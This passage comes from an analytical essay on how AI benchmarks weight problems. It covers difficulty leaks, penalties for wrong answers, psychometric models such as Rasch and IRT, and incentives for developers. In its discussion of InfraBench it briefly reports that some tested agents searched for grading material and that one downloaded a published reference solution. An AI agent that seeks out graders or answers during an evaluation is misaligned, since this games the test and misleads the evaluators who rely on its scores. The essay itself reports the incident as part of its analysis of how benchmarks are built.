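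An agent can also fail in a way that labels would not prevent. Wang and colleagues describe a programming contest in which DeepSeek-Chat used all ten of its actions on one problem without solving it. Working on problems separately, it had solved four of the other five with two actions each. Accurate tier labels would have made its choice look sensible, because the problem it chose was from the easy tier and two of the four it had solved separately were from the medium tier.

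The three benchmarks differ in too many ways for a comparison of their results to show the effect of difficulty weights. TRIAGE scores a plan the model never carries out, while the other two score finished work. USACOArena returns a verdict after each submission, gives every agent the same credit limit and covers only programming. None of the models in R³-Bench appear in either of the other studies. A cleaner test would keep the contests, models and budgets of R³-Bench and change only the prompt. Wang and colleagues already have prompts with and without difficulty labels, but still need one in which harder tiers earn more points.

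### Leaks that equal weights leave open

Equal weights remove only one source of information about difficulty. If a designer gives six problems one point each but lists them from easiest to hardest, a system that recognizes this convention can infer as much about their difficulty as it could from six different weights. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta shuffle the problems to avoid this, as do Wang and colleagues.

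Shuffling stops the order from revealing difficulty, but the order still affects the score. In R³-Bench without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, with either budget. When the budget was tight, models used between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, compared with 16.7% in an even split. A model that does this scores higher when the first problem happens to be one it can solve with little output. Fifty contests per field should average out most of this luck, but a benchmark with only a few contests would have noisier scores.

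Problem names and numbers can also reveal difficulty. In Zhou and colleagues' list, the problem numbers rise with the division. In the December contest, 1443 to 1445 are Bronze, 1446 to 1448 are Silver, 1449 to 1451 are Gold and 1452 to 1454 are Platinum. The other three contests follow the same pattern. If the prompt uses these numbers, an agent can sort them and recover all four divisions before opening a problem, even if the problem's details omit the division. A model may also recognize the numbers from its training data, since public datasets such as *USACO Judge* list USACO problems with their numbers and divisions.

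Many of the programming problems in R³-Bench come from Codeforces, a competition site where later letters in a contest usually mark harder problems. In one of the contests that Wang and colleagues describe, the easy problems were originally lettered A, B and B, the medium ones E and F, and the hard one F. Wang and colleagues relabel the six problems from A to F in random order, which removes this clue. The prompt still contains the problems' titles, so a model that has memorized a problem may also have memorized its difficulty. TRIAGE includes problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose questions generally get harder from number 1 to number 15. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta don't give the format of their problem identifiers, but identifiers that kept the original numbering would reveal some of the difficulty information that the equal values hide.

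Time limits are harder to remove, because a solver needs them to decide how efficient its program must be. A programming problem often states how many seconds a solution may run, and the limits in *USACO Judge* range from 2 to 6 seconds. An unusually long limit may suggest a hard problem, though this is probably a weak clue. A designer can use the same limit for every problem, as Al Nazi and Roy Dipta do when they grade programs with five seconds per test, but this only works if the limit suits all of the problems.

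The size of the shared budget can also indicate how demanding the pool is as a whole. In TRIAGE, the budget is a fixed fraction of the tokens that the model used on the same pool. If a model gets 60,000 tokens for 30 problems and knows that this is half of what it used, it can infer that it used an average of 4,000 tokens per problem. The prompt doesn't include the fraction, so 60,000 could also be a quarter of what it used, or an average of 8,000 per problem. Even with the fraction, the model wouldn't learn which problems are hard. Difficulty weights show which problems are harder, but not how demanding the pool is overall.

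Wang and colleagues set each model's budget from its average token use over all the contests in a field. All 50 contests in the field share that budget, so its size doesn't show which are harder. Giving every model the same budget would reveal even less, but it would put some models under much more pressure than others. In the abstract reasoning contests without tools, the tighter budget was 15,500 tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which reasons at length before answering, and 36 tokens for GPT-5.5, which ran with its reasoning switched off.

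## Does the tested system have to know the scoring rule?

The second step of Halmes's argument is that the tester must disclose the weights, because a group can't aim for the highest score without knowing how the tester combines its results. The dilemma depends on this step, because if a system can do just as well without knowing the weights, the tester can give hard problems more weight and keep the weights secret.

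### What a wrong guess costs

In the earlier example with six problems, the best plan under equal weights is to solve the three easy problems and the two medium ones. If easy, medium and hard problems are worth 1, 2 and 6 points, the best plan is to solve the hard problem and two easy ones. Suppose the designer doesn't mention the weights, and two equally able systems guess differently. Under equal weights, the system that guessed right solves five problems and the other solves three. Under the difficulty weights, the system that guessed right scores 8 out of 13 points and the other scores 7.

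Psychometricians call these differences construct-irrelevant variance, which ETS defines as score differences caused by anything other than the knowledge, skills or traits a test is supposed to measure. This is a good reason to disclose the weights, because otherwise nobody reading the results could tell a bad planner from a good planner who guessed the weights wrong.

Still, a system can plan for a score it doesn't fully know, by choosing the plan with the highest expected score. If it believes that the weights are unrelated to its chances of success, the expected score of a plan is

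$$E[S] = \sum_{j=1}^{m} E[w_j]\, p_j\, z_j,$$

where $p_j$ is again its chance of solving problem $j$ and $z_j$ is 1 for the problems it attempts. In other words, it can plan as if every problem had its average weight. In the example, a system that considers both schemes equally likely expects 69% of the available points from the five easier problems and 56% from the plan with the hard one. It should attempt the hard problem only if it is more than 81% sure that the points are 1, 2 and 6. Since equal weighting is the usual practice for AI benchmarks, a system that hears nothing about weights would normally do well to assume it.

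### When the weights make no difference

The weights matter in this example because the problems share a budget. Suppose instead that each problem has its own budget, and let $a_j$ be what the system does on problem $j$. The score is then the sum of the terms $w_j x_j(a_j)$, and the system can maximize each term separately because no choice on one problem limits the choices on another. Multiplying a term by a positive number doesn't change which action makes it largest, so the best behaviour is the same whether a problem counts for 1 point or 100.

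Halmes's premise therefore fails for the many benchmarks that run one question at a time. Their designers could hide difficulty weights without putting any system at a disadvantage. But they would also have less reason to hide them, because knowing which problems are hard helps a system much less when it doesn't have to divide its effort. A shared budget creates both the need to know the weights and the main harm from revealing difficulty, so the two usually occur together.

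The one exception is an agent that stops early to save effort, as the agents in OpenFrontiers seemed to do. If it knew the weights, it might keep working on a problem with a weight of 100 but not on one with a weight of 1.

### Penalties and partial credit

A system may need to know other parts of the scoring rule even when it gets one question at a time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues this about penalties for wrong answers. It says that language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such a rule, a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so a model should always guess.

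Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, $t$, to the instructions. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering is better than abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0.$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. Kalai and colleagues give 2 points for 0.75, apparently by mistake. A target of zero gives ordinary scoring with no penalty.

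Giving partial credit for a blank answer has the same effect. If a designer multiplies every score by $1-t$ and then adds $t$, a correct answer is worth 1, a mistake 0 and a blank $t$. A system should therefore answer the same questions whether a test gives a quarter of a point for a blank or deducts a third of a point for a mistake.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 60% chance for each of the other 40, and it has accurate estimates of these chances. The table shows its expected score with two strategies.

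| Strategy | No penalty | Penalty of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 questions | 81 | 24 |
| Answer only the 60 safer ones | 57 | 48 |

A model that knows the penalty can choose the better strategy each time, for scores of 81 and 48. A model that doesn't know it has to pick one strategy without knowing which will score better. Kalai and colleagues argue that no single model is best in general when the threshold is hidden, except one that is always right, but that one model may be best at every setting when the threshold is stated. Stating the threshold also lets a tester repeat the questions at different thresholds and check whether the model answers fewer of them, and makes fewer mistakes, as the threshold rises.

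Announcing a penalty that is the same for every question doesn't reveal which ones are hard. The model still has to judge its own chance of answering each question correctly, which the designer may want to test. Difficulty weights don't change whether the model should answer. If a question counts five times as much, both the gain and the penalty are five times as large, so the threshold stays at $t$. A model that answers questions one at a time therefore needs to know the penalty but not the weights.

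Kalai and colleagues would also accept arbitrary or even random targets. Random targets could vary by question without revealing anything about difficulty. But if a designer set higher targets for questions where a wrong answer is especially tempting, the instructions would reveal which questions those are.

Partial credit for unfinished work can change the best behaviour too. Suppose an agent has time for one more attempt at a programming problem. It can write a simple program that will pass 60% of the tests, or try a more ambitious one that has a 40% chance of passing all of them and otherwise passes none. If the score is the share of tests passed, the simple program is the better choice, with 0.6 against an expected 0.4. The ambitious program is better if only a perfect program counts, because the simple one would then score 0. The agent needs to know which rule applies to choose sensibly,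 and one sentence would be enough to state the rule for every problem.

TRIAGE didn't warn models that, when allocations were binding, a problem would earn nothing if its token estimate was too low. Models that knew this might have set aside more tokens for each problem and attempted fewer problems. The low scores under binding allocations may therefore partly reflect a reasonable misunderstanding of the task. The prompt could have included this warning without revealing anything about which problems were hard.

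### Standards for tests of people

In the United States, the main professional guide to testing is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint publication of three professional bodies, one each for education research, psychology and educational measurement. According to the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003), a developer who gives items different weights should document the reasons for them and the process used to set them. If the weights come from data, the sample should be large and representative of the population that the test is for. A developer could follow this rule by explaining the weights in a technical manual, without printing them on the test.

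ETS, a large American testing organization, has standards under which its staff should tell test takers about suitable test-taking strategies and about scoring procedures that may affect their results, such as partial credit. For questions that people answer in their own words, ETS also recommends giving them the scoring rubrics and sample responses well before the test, where possible and appropriate. At a minimum, test takers should get a clear description of the tasks and of how graders will assess their responses.

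The standard on scoring procedures has an exception for cases where the information would be "inconsistent with the purpose for testing". Difficulty weights could fall under this exception if judging difficulty is part of what the test measures. A penalty for wrong answers usually would not, because test takers need to know about it to decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that several exams with such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, clearly stated the grading system in their instructions.

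### A benchmark that hides its weights

*WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) discloses only part of its scoring rule. The tested models read a Chinese mystery story in numbered sentences, select the sentences that contain key clues and name the people involved in the crime. In the second of two stories, 20 of the 134 sentences are key clues, worth 1 to 4 points each depending on their importance and how difficult the inference is. A model gains 2 points for each correct person it names and loses 2 to 8 points for each wrong one, with the heaviest penalties for the most convincing suspects.

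The prompt gives the number of key clues, the maximum number of sentences a model may select, and the rule that naming a wrong person loses points but selecting a wrong sentence does not. It leaves out the points for each clue and the size of each penalty, though Zou and Xu publish both in the paper. They worried that a model with the full table would manage risk instead of reasoning about the story. For example, it might name fewer people to avoid a large penalty, or guess at the most valuable clues. They call this construct-irrelevant variance, which a wrong guess about the weights can also cause.

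An even simpler reason to hide the table is that it would give away the answers, because only key sentences have points and only wrong people have penalties.

But if the size of the penalties is hidden, a model can't work out how confident it should be before naming someone. If a correct name earns 2 points and a wrong one loses $L$, the model should name a person when its confidence is above $L/(L+2)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 2 points and 80% for a penalty of 8. A model that is 65% sure about a suspect should name them under the smaller penalty but not the larger one, so its score depends partly on which penalty it assumes. Zou and Xu could have avoided this by setting one penalty for every wrong name and stating it in the prompt. Their first story did have a uniform penalty of 5 points.

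The instructions for the second story also told models they didn't have to use their full allowance of sentences if they weren't confident. Since wrong sentences aren't penalized, selecting fewer can only lower the expected score. A model that followed this advice would do worse than an equally able one that ignored it and worked from the scoring rule.

Zou and Xu did not run the stories with the full payoffs shown, so their results can't confirm that models would have become more strategic. In the second story, 31 of the 37 runs they could score named the same wrong set of people. If the models were very confident in that answer, knowing the penalties would have changed little. In Fan and colleagues' exams, the models hardly adjusted their effort to the points they saw, so they would probably have scored about the same without seeing them.

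### Uncertain weights as an incentive

Economists have studied a different reason for secrecy, which is that uncertainty may stop people from concentrating on whatever is rewarded most. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they couldn't predict which part the examiners would test.

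In their model, a principal pays an agent for two tasks, and only the agent knows which one is easier for them. If the agent finds the first task easier, the cost of putting effort $e_1$ and $e_2$ into the two tasks is

$$c(e_1, e_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(e_1 + \lambda e_2)^2,$$

where $\lambda > 1$ shows how much more costly effort on the second task is. An agent of the other type has the same cost function with the tasks reversed. The principal sees only a noisy measure of performance on each task, and would like effort on both.

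If the principal announces the same pay rate for both tasks, the agent works only on the easier one. Paying $\lambda$ times as much for the harder task would make the agent willing to do both, but the principal doesn't know which task is harder for the agent. Offering a choice of two pay schemes doesn't solve this, because the agent would choose the one that pays extra for the task they find easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear pay schemes gets both types of agent to work on both tasks.

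The principal can instead announce that a coin flip will decide which task pays more, and flip the coin after the agent has done the work. An agent who has worked on only one task now risks being paid very little. Working on both reduces that risk, so a sufficiently risk-averse agent divides their effort. In the simplest version, the chosen task pays at rate $\beta$ and the other pays nothing. An agent who works on both tasks then puts more effort into the easier one by the amount

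$$e_{\text{easy}} - e_{\text{hard}} = \frac{\ln \lambda}{r\beta},$$

where $r$ measures the agent's risk aversion. With $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, an agent with $r = 4$ puts 55% of their effort into the easier task. With $r = 1$ the share rises to 71%, and with $r = 0.4$ the agent ignores the harder task completely.

The principal has to pay a risk-averse agent more to accept this uncertainty, and pay that depends mostly on one noisy measure is less predictable than pay based on both. Ederer and colleagues show that announcing the scheme is better if the principal knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough, or if the principal doesn't care enough about balance. Secrecy can be better when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when the agent is very risk-averse and the performance measures are accurate.

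The model gives little reason to hide the weights from a system during a test. A system that maximizes its expected score is risk-neutral, so uncertainty about the weights gives it no reason to balance its effort across problems. If the designer assigns the weights at random and keeps them secret, every problem has the same expected weight, and the best plan is the same as under equal weighting. The secrecy then only makes the score noisier. For example, a system with a 50% chance on each of 100 independent problems has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in its score. If only 50 randomly chosen problems count, the standard deviation rises to about 7 points.

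Balance may also be the wrong goal for a test with a shared budget, because a good planner should skip problems it can't solve. Bentham's argument is about preparation, so it applies better to developers who might train a model for the parts of a benchmark that count most.

### Which parts a system needs

| Part of the scoring rule | When the system needs it | Does it reveal which problems are hard? |
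|---|---|---|
| Penalty for wrong answers | When it may leave a problem unanswered | No, if the penalty is the same for all problems |
| Partial credit | When it must choose between a safe partial answer and a risky full one | No, if the same rule covers all problems |
| Cost of extra actions or tokens | When using fewer would raise its score | No, if the rate is the same for all problems |
| Weight of each problem | When effort on one problem takes effort from another | Yes, if the weights follow difficulty |

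Only the case in the last row creates the conflict that Halmes describes. The premise is therefore reasonable for groups that must divide their agents among problems and for language models with a shared budget, but it doesn't hold for benchmarks in general. Equal weighting satisfies the premise easily, since the designer only has to state that all problems count the same.

A designer who wants unequal weights could announce that easy, medium and hard problems are worth 1, 2 and 6 points without labelling the problems. (If the weights were set after the test, even the designer wouldn't know them in advance.) In the six-problem example, a system that recognized each problem's difficulty could still find the plan worth 8 points. But it would have to predict which problems the designer considers hard, and these may not be the ones that are hard for the system. Without labels, a model might correctly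 predict that a problem would be easy for it, as Gemini 2.5 Pro might have done with the Platinum problem it solved with so few resources, and still fail to identify it as worth ten points.

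## What does equal weighting give up?

Suppose a benchmark for research assistants has 90 routine problems and ten that need original work. One developer improves a system from solving 80 of the routine problems to solving 85, and another improves a system from solving none of the other ten to solving five. Under equal weights both systems gain five percentage points, although the second improvement may matter far more to someone who wants help with research. Equal weights also let whoever collects the problems determine how much easy and hard ones count, through the number of each they include.

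There are two arguments against equal weighting. The measurement argument is that success on a hard problem is better evidence of ability, so it should count for more. The incentive argument is that developers will work on whatever raises the score with the least effort, so the score should reward what matters. Psychometrics has a fairly clear answer to the measurement argument.

### Weights in the Rasch and two-parameter models

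The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, is the item response curve with no guessing and the same discrimination for every problem. A system of ability $\theta$ solves problem $j$ with probability $e^{\theta-b_j}/(1+e^{\theta-b_j})$. If the results on different problems are independent once ability is fixed, the probability of a full set of results is the product

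$$\prod_{j} \frac{e^{x_j(\theta-b_j)}}{1+e^{\theta-b_j}} = e^{\theta \sum_j x_j} \cdot \frac{e^{-\sum_j x_j b_j}}{\prod_j (1+e^{\theta-b_j})}.$$

The results $x_j$ and the ability $\theta$ appear together only in the first factor, which depends on the results only through $\sum_j x_j$, the number of solved problems. Once we know this number, knowing which problems the system solved doesn't change the estimate of its ability. Statisticians call such a number a sufficient statistic.

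Success on a hard problem is better evidence of ability than success on an easy one, but a system with the same total must have failed something easier, and that counts against it just as strongly. For example, a system of a certain ability might solve an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. If it solves the hard one and fails the easy one, its results are 0.9 above expectation and 0.9 below. If it solves the easy one and fails the hard one, they are 0.1 above and 0.1 below. The differences cancel out in both cases, so both lead to the same ability estimate.

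In the earlier test with four easy problems and one hard one, system A solved four problems and system B solved three. The Rasch model ranks A above B no matter how hard the hard problem is. If the model is right, using difficulty weights to reverse this order was a mistake.

The two-parameter model lets each problem have its own discrimination $a_j$. The exponent becomes $a_j x_j(\theta - b_j)$, and the factor that links results to ability becomes $e^{\theta \sum_j a_j x_j}$. The best score is therefore a weighted sum in which each problem's weight is its discrimination, as Allan Birnbaum showed in 1968. The weight again doesn't depend on the difficulty $b_j$. If an easy problem has a discrimination of 1.5 and a hard one 0.5, the easy one should count three times as much.

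Guessing makes the case for difficulty weights worse. In the three-parameter model, the best weight for a problem is

$$\frac{a_j\,(P_j - c_j)}{P_j\,(1-c_j)},$$

where $P_j$ is the system's chance of a correct answer and $c_j$ the chance for pure guessing. Take two four-option questions with $a = 1$ and $c = 0.25$, one easy ($b = -2$) and one hard ($b = 2$). For a system of ability 0, the best weights are 0.97 for the easy question and 0.35 for the hard one, because a correct answer to the hard one is probably luck. These weights depend on the system's ability, so no fixed set is best for every system.

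Measurement theory therefore doesn't imply that harder problems should count more, but equal weighting can still lose information. Suppose half of the problems have a discrimination of 0.5 and half 1.5, and a system has an even chance of solving each one. Equal weights then capture 80% of the available information about its ability, so 100 equally weighted problems measure it about as precisely as 80 with the best weights. Weighting by difficulty can lose a similar amount when it is the wrong choice. If the Rasch model holds and each problem in the harder half counts four points instead of one, the score of a system midway between the two levels of difficulty has only 74% of the information in the plain count.

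Discrimination weights also require results from many models. With only a dozen, the correlation between success on one problem and the total score has a standard error of about 0.3, so many of the estimated weights would be mostly noise. One advantage they have over weights based on pass rates is that they help identify problems with wrong answer keys. Good systems fail such a problem, so it looks extremely hard, and a rule that favors low pass rates will give it one of the highest weights. Its discrimination, however, will be close to zero or negative, which is a warning to remove it.

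Publishing discrimination weights would reveal difficulty only to the extent that the two are related. The formula for normally distributed quantities shows that a correlation of 0.3 between them reveals 0.07 bits per problem, and a correlation of 0.5 reveals 0.21 bits. The figure depends on how the designer measures discrimination. If the measure is the correlation between success on a problem and the total score, problems that nearly every system solves or nearly every system fails tend to get low weights, so a low weight would suggest that a problem is either very easy or very hard, but not which.

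### Why different weights often give similar rankings

Even the right weights may improve a ranking very little. In *Weighting Systems for Linear Functions of Correlated Variables When There Is No Dependent Variable* (1938), Samuel Wilks proved that two different sets of positive weights produce almost the same composite when it combines many positively correlated measurements. The part the measurements share adds up under either set of weights, while the differences between the weights average out as more measurements are added.

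The table shows how quickly this happens by comparing equal weights with a scheme in which a random half of the problems count four points each and the rest count one. The last column assumes that the two scores are jointly normal across systems.

| Correlation between any two problems | Number of problems | Correlation between the two scores | Pairs of systems in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
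| 0.1 | 10 | 0.92 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.985 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.998 | 2% |
| 0 | Any number | 0.86 | 17% |

Even when the correlation between individual problems is only 0.1, scores under the two weightings agree almost completely with 100 problems. One pair of systems in twenty still changes order, mostly pairs with close scores. The choice of weights can therefore change the order of the top few systems when they are within a point of each other, and that order may be all that readers of the leaderboard care about.

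Howard Wainer (1976) reached a similar conclusion about prediction in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*. A forecaster who puts all the predictors on the same scale, orients them so that higher values predict higher outcomes, and weights them equally loses little accuracy compared with the best possible weights. Equal weights can even predict new cases better than weights estimated from a small sample, which partly fit that sample's noise. Wainer's result assumes that every predictor is of some use, so it doesn't justify keeping broken problems in a benchmark.

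The insensitivity also disappears if a few problems dominate the score. When Zhou and colleagues changed the point values in USACOArena to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the three Platinum problems in a contest made up 90% of the total weight. Adding more Bronze problems to that contest would hardly change the ranking.

Difficulty weights can violate another condition. In the table, a random half of the problems get the extra points, but a designer who weights by difficulty gives them all to the hard half, which may require a different ability. Suppose that ability on the easy half and ability on the hard half correlate at 0.5 across systems. With very many problems, the score under equal weights and the score with four points for hard problems then correlate at 0.94, and about 11% of pairs of systems switch order. Adding problems doesn't reduce that percentage, because the two scores measure different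 mixtures of abilities.

### The dispute over sum scores

Psychometricians have recently argued about whether researchers should use plain sums at all. In *Thinking Twice About Sum Scores*, Daniel McNeish and Melissa Gordon Wolf (2020) show that adding up items involves strong assumptions. A sum score corresponds to a very restrictive factor model, in which every item reflects the same unobserved trait equally strongly and has the same amount of error. Researchers rarely check whether their data fit this model. McNeish and Wolf want them to justify a sum score by the same standards as any other scoring model.

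Klaas Sijtsma, Jules Ellis and Denny Borsboom (2024) defend the sum score in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*. They argue that using a sum doesn't commit a researcher to that factor model, because much weaker assumptions are enough to justify ranking by the sum. Suppose a single ability lies behind all the answers, the answers are independent once ability is fixed, and the chance of success on each problem never falls as ability rises. Then test takers with higher sums have higher abilities on average. For problems scored 0 or 1, this holds whatever the shape of the curves relating ability to the chance of success, so the problems may differ in discrimination as well as difficulty.

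Both sides are right about different uses. The weaker assumptions justify a ranking, on average, but they don't make equal weights the most precise choice or give meaning to the size of a gap between two scores. People mostly want a ranking from a leaderboard, so Sijtsma and colleagues' argument carries over well. Its weak point is the assumption of a single ability, which is hard to reconcile with Luo and colleagues' two models that had nearly equal totals, though one was better at adjective order and the other at logic puzzles. When a benchmark mixes several abilities, discrimination weights don't fix this, because a problem can discriminate well on one ability and poorly on another. The designer has to decide how much each ability matters.

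### What happened when benchmarks weighted by difficulty

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, tested 18 combinations of an agent program and a language model on 12 tasks in managing computer systems, such as recovering a database or removing a crashed server from a cluster. After each attempt, a program runs a series of checks on the result. On ten of the tasks, a check has the weight

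$$w = (1 - p) + 0.1,$$

where $p$ is the share of all recorded attempts that passed it. The weight ranges from 0.1 for a check that every attempt passed to 1.1 for one that none did. The score on a task is the weighted share of passed checks, and the 12 tasks count equally.

Difficulty-based weights can change a single score by a large amount. For example, if no attempt passes the hardest of eight checks and 92% of attempts pass each of the others, the hardest check has a weight of 1.1 and the other seven about 0.18 each. An attempt that passes all but the hardest check then scores about 0.53, compared with 0.875 under equal weights. Gao and colleagues wanted to lower the scores of near misses like this, and as a result few attempts score between 0.7 and 1.

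They report that the weights widened the separation between systems, but they don't give an equally weighted ranking, so we can't tell whether any systems changed places. The share of attempts that passed every check offers a partial test, because it doesn't depend on the weights. It puts the same four systems at the top in the same order, from Claude Code with Fable 5 at 77.8% to Qoder CLI with Qwen3.8 Max at 69.4%. The two orders differ somewhat below the top four, but they would probably differ under equal weights too, since only the score gives partial credit.

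Gao and colleagues justify the low weights for easy checks by saying that a check nearly every attempt passes does little to distinguish systems. That is correct, but a check that no attempt passes does not distinguish them either, and their formula gives it the highest weight.

A check's pass rate can also be low more because agents overlook a step than because the step is hard. One task came from a real incident at a university computing centre, where an operator had to restore a service and then remove a marker showing that the incident was still open. Only one of 54 attempts removed the marker, so this check has a weight of about 1.08, nearly eleven times that of a check every attempt passes. Removing the marker is probably easy for an agent that tries. The high weight may still be right, but because operators want the incident closed, not because the step is hard.

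The agents couldn't have used these weights to plan, because Gao and colleagues computed them from the finished attempts. The researchers have since frozen the weights in a public scoring rubric, so later systems could access them. Leaving the weights out of the prompt may not hide them. Agents in eight of the 18 combinations searched for the grading material, and in one combination an agent twice downloaded the published reference solution.

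*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses difficulty to adjust the score for a whole run, and weights all questions within a run equally. The benchmark generates questions about randomly chosen people, places and works from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so one run may be harder than another. It estimates a run's difficulty from how well known the subjects are and how obscure the requested facts are, then multiplies the run's accuracy by its difficulty relative to the average. A model that scores 44% on a run 5% harder than average gets 46.2%.

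Across 25 models with ten runs of 150 questions each, this adjustment changed the mean accuracy from 45.30% to 45.25% and reduced the average standard deviation between a model's runs from 2.57 to 2.45 percentage points. The mean would barely change even if difficulty weights made a difference, because the adjustment factors average about 1 by design and upward and downward corrections cancel. The modest drop in variation is therefore more relevant. Robertson and colleagues publish only the adjusted accuracy for each model, so their results don't show whether the ranking changed, though it probably changed very little over ten runs.

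Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, measured the effect on a ranking directly. They took the results of 30 models on 35,550 questions from six benchmarks and computed a competence score $C_i$ for each model and a difficulty score $D_j$ for each question together:

$$C_i \propto \sum_{j \text{ solved by } i} \frac{D_j}{n_j}, \qquad D_j \propto \sum_{i \text{ failed } j} \frac{C_i}{f_i}.$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of models that solved question $j$, and $f_i$ is the number of questions that model $i$ failed. The method divides each question's difficulty score among the models that solved it, and each model's competence score among the questions it failed. A question therefore gets a higher difficulty score when competent models fail it, and a model gets a higher competence score when it solves difficult questions. Repeating the calculation leads to stable scores, helped by a small equal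 share that the method gives every model and question. This step is borrowed from PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages.

The rule rewards rare successes twice, through the difficulty score and through the number of models that solved the question. Even if two questions had the same difficulty score, a model would gain 15 times as much from one that it alone solved as from one that it and 14 others solved.

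Kendall's tau between the new order and the order by accuracy was 0.85, which means, ignoring ties, that about 33 of the 435 pairs of models changed places. Most of these pairs were close in accuracy, but Qwen2-0.5B, with an accuracy of 20.2%, moved ahead of DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, with 30.5%, because it solved 5.5% of the hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solved 2.4%. Near the top, Gemini 1.5 Pro overtook GPT-4o for the same reason.

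These changes may not be improvements. Several of the six benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so the small model may have answered some of the hard ones correctly by guessing. In the three-parameter model, a weak system's correct answers to hard questions should count least, but here they outweigh a lead of ten percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a simulation in which the correct ranking is known. Two of its five invented models each solve 85 of 100 questions, but one solves five hard and ten medium questions while the other solves four hard and eleven medium. The new method ranks the first model higher, and the Rasch model ties them. Zhang and colleagues count the tie as an error because they defined the correct ranking as the one that favours success on harder questions. The simulation therefore confirms that their method applies this preference, but it gives no independent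 reason for it.

Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence on difficulty itself. Twenty people judged which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. The method agreed with the majority on 90% of the pairs, compared with 62.9% for a simple count of failures. But the scores depend on which models are included. With only large models, the method rated 58% of the questions as overly easy, and with only small or only medium-sized models, it rated more than 30% as impossible.

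Hariri and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods, and difficulty weights, including an inverse-difficulty rule, were among those that changed the ranking most. Depending on the question set, 19 to 34 of the methods gave exactly the same order as accuracy. On one of the easier sets, a Rasch ranking had a tau of 0.997 with accuracy. Theory predicts this close agreement because only the number of solved problems counts in a Rasch model.

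When Hariri and colleagues used one attempt per question instead of 80, the best methods had an average tau of 0.78 to 0.86 with the full ranking by accuracy. That is not far above the lowest values for any method with all 80 attempts. The noise from running a 30-question test only once can therefore change a ranking nearly as much as switching to the most unusual scoring rule.

### Equal weights and the mix of problems

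Critics can reply that equal weighting doesn't really treat all difficulties equally. If 70 of 100 problems are easy, easy problems make up 70% of the score. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, build a theory on this observation. They describe a benchmark by how its problems are spread along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, and compare this with a target, the spread that the designer actually cares about. If $G_B$ is the gap between two models' scores on the benchmark and $G_\mu$ is the gap they would have under the target, then

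$$|G_B - G_\mu| \le L \cdot W_1.$$

$W_1$ is the average distance problems would have to move along the scale to match the target. $L$ limits how fast the difference between the two models can change with difficulty. If one model has the same lead over the other at every difficulty, $L$ is zero and the mix of problems can't affect their gap. The models' order can't flip when their gap under the target is larger than $L \cdot W_1$.

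Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the problems in 25 benchmarks with a version of the Rasch model, using results from 12 language models for most benchmarks. With an even spread of difficulty as the target, $W_1$ was at least 0.10 for ten of the benchmarks. For MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it was 0.164. If one model's lead over another changes at a steady rate from the easiest problems to the hardest, by at most 20 percentage points in total, the mix of problems in MATH-500 can distort their gap by at most 3.3 points. A model with a larger lead under an even spread would stay ahead on MATH-500, but many leads on leaderboards are smaller. The main results don't include rankings recalculated for an even spread, so they show only that models could change places.

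Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an even spread isn't necessarily the right target. They defend it as the default when a designer doesn't know where on the scale two models will differ. They prove that it is the only target under which the measured gap can never fall below the average gap across all difficulties. But which mix counts as even depends on the scale, and stretching the hard end would change that mix while keeping the problems in the same order. The benchmarks with high values may also have been designed for a purpose that calls for many problems of similar difficulty.

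Reweighting can correct a benchmark's mix of difficulties only where there are problems to weight. Sun and colleagues found that eight of the 25 benchmarks had a stretch of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale with no problems. The widest, in a set of 40 competition questions called AMC23, covered 22% of the scale. A model could improve a lot on problems of that difficulty and its score would rise almost not at all under any weights, so the designer would have to add problems at that difficulty.

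### Weights as incentives for developers

The incentive argument doesn't depend on whether weights improve measurement. Haupt and colleagues work out which published weights would make a laboratory's training effort most useful to society. Their solution is easiest to follow in the case of one problem and one kind of training.

Suppose that effort $a$ raises the expected result by $Aa$ and costs the laboratory $\tfrac{1}{2}Ca^2$. The result also has random noise with variance $s$, for example because two training runs with the same settings turn out differently. The designer gives the problem the weight $v$, and the laboratory dislikes risk to a degree $r$. It chooses the effort that maximizes

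$$vAa - \tfrac{1}{2}Ca^2 - \tfrac{r}{2}v^2 s.$$

The best choice is $a = vA/C$, so the expected result is $vx$, where $x = A^2/C$ measures how easily training improves it. If society values each unit of improvement at $w$, the net benefit after the costs of effort and risk is

$$wxv - \tfrac{1}{2}xv^2 - \tfrac{r}{2}sv^2,$$

and this is largest when

$$v^* = \frac{xw}{x + rs}.$$

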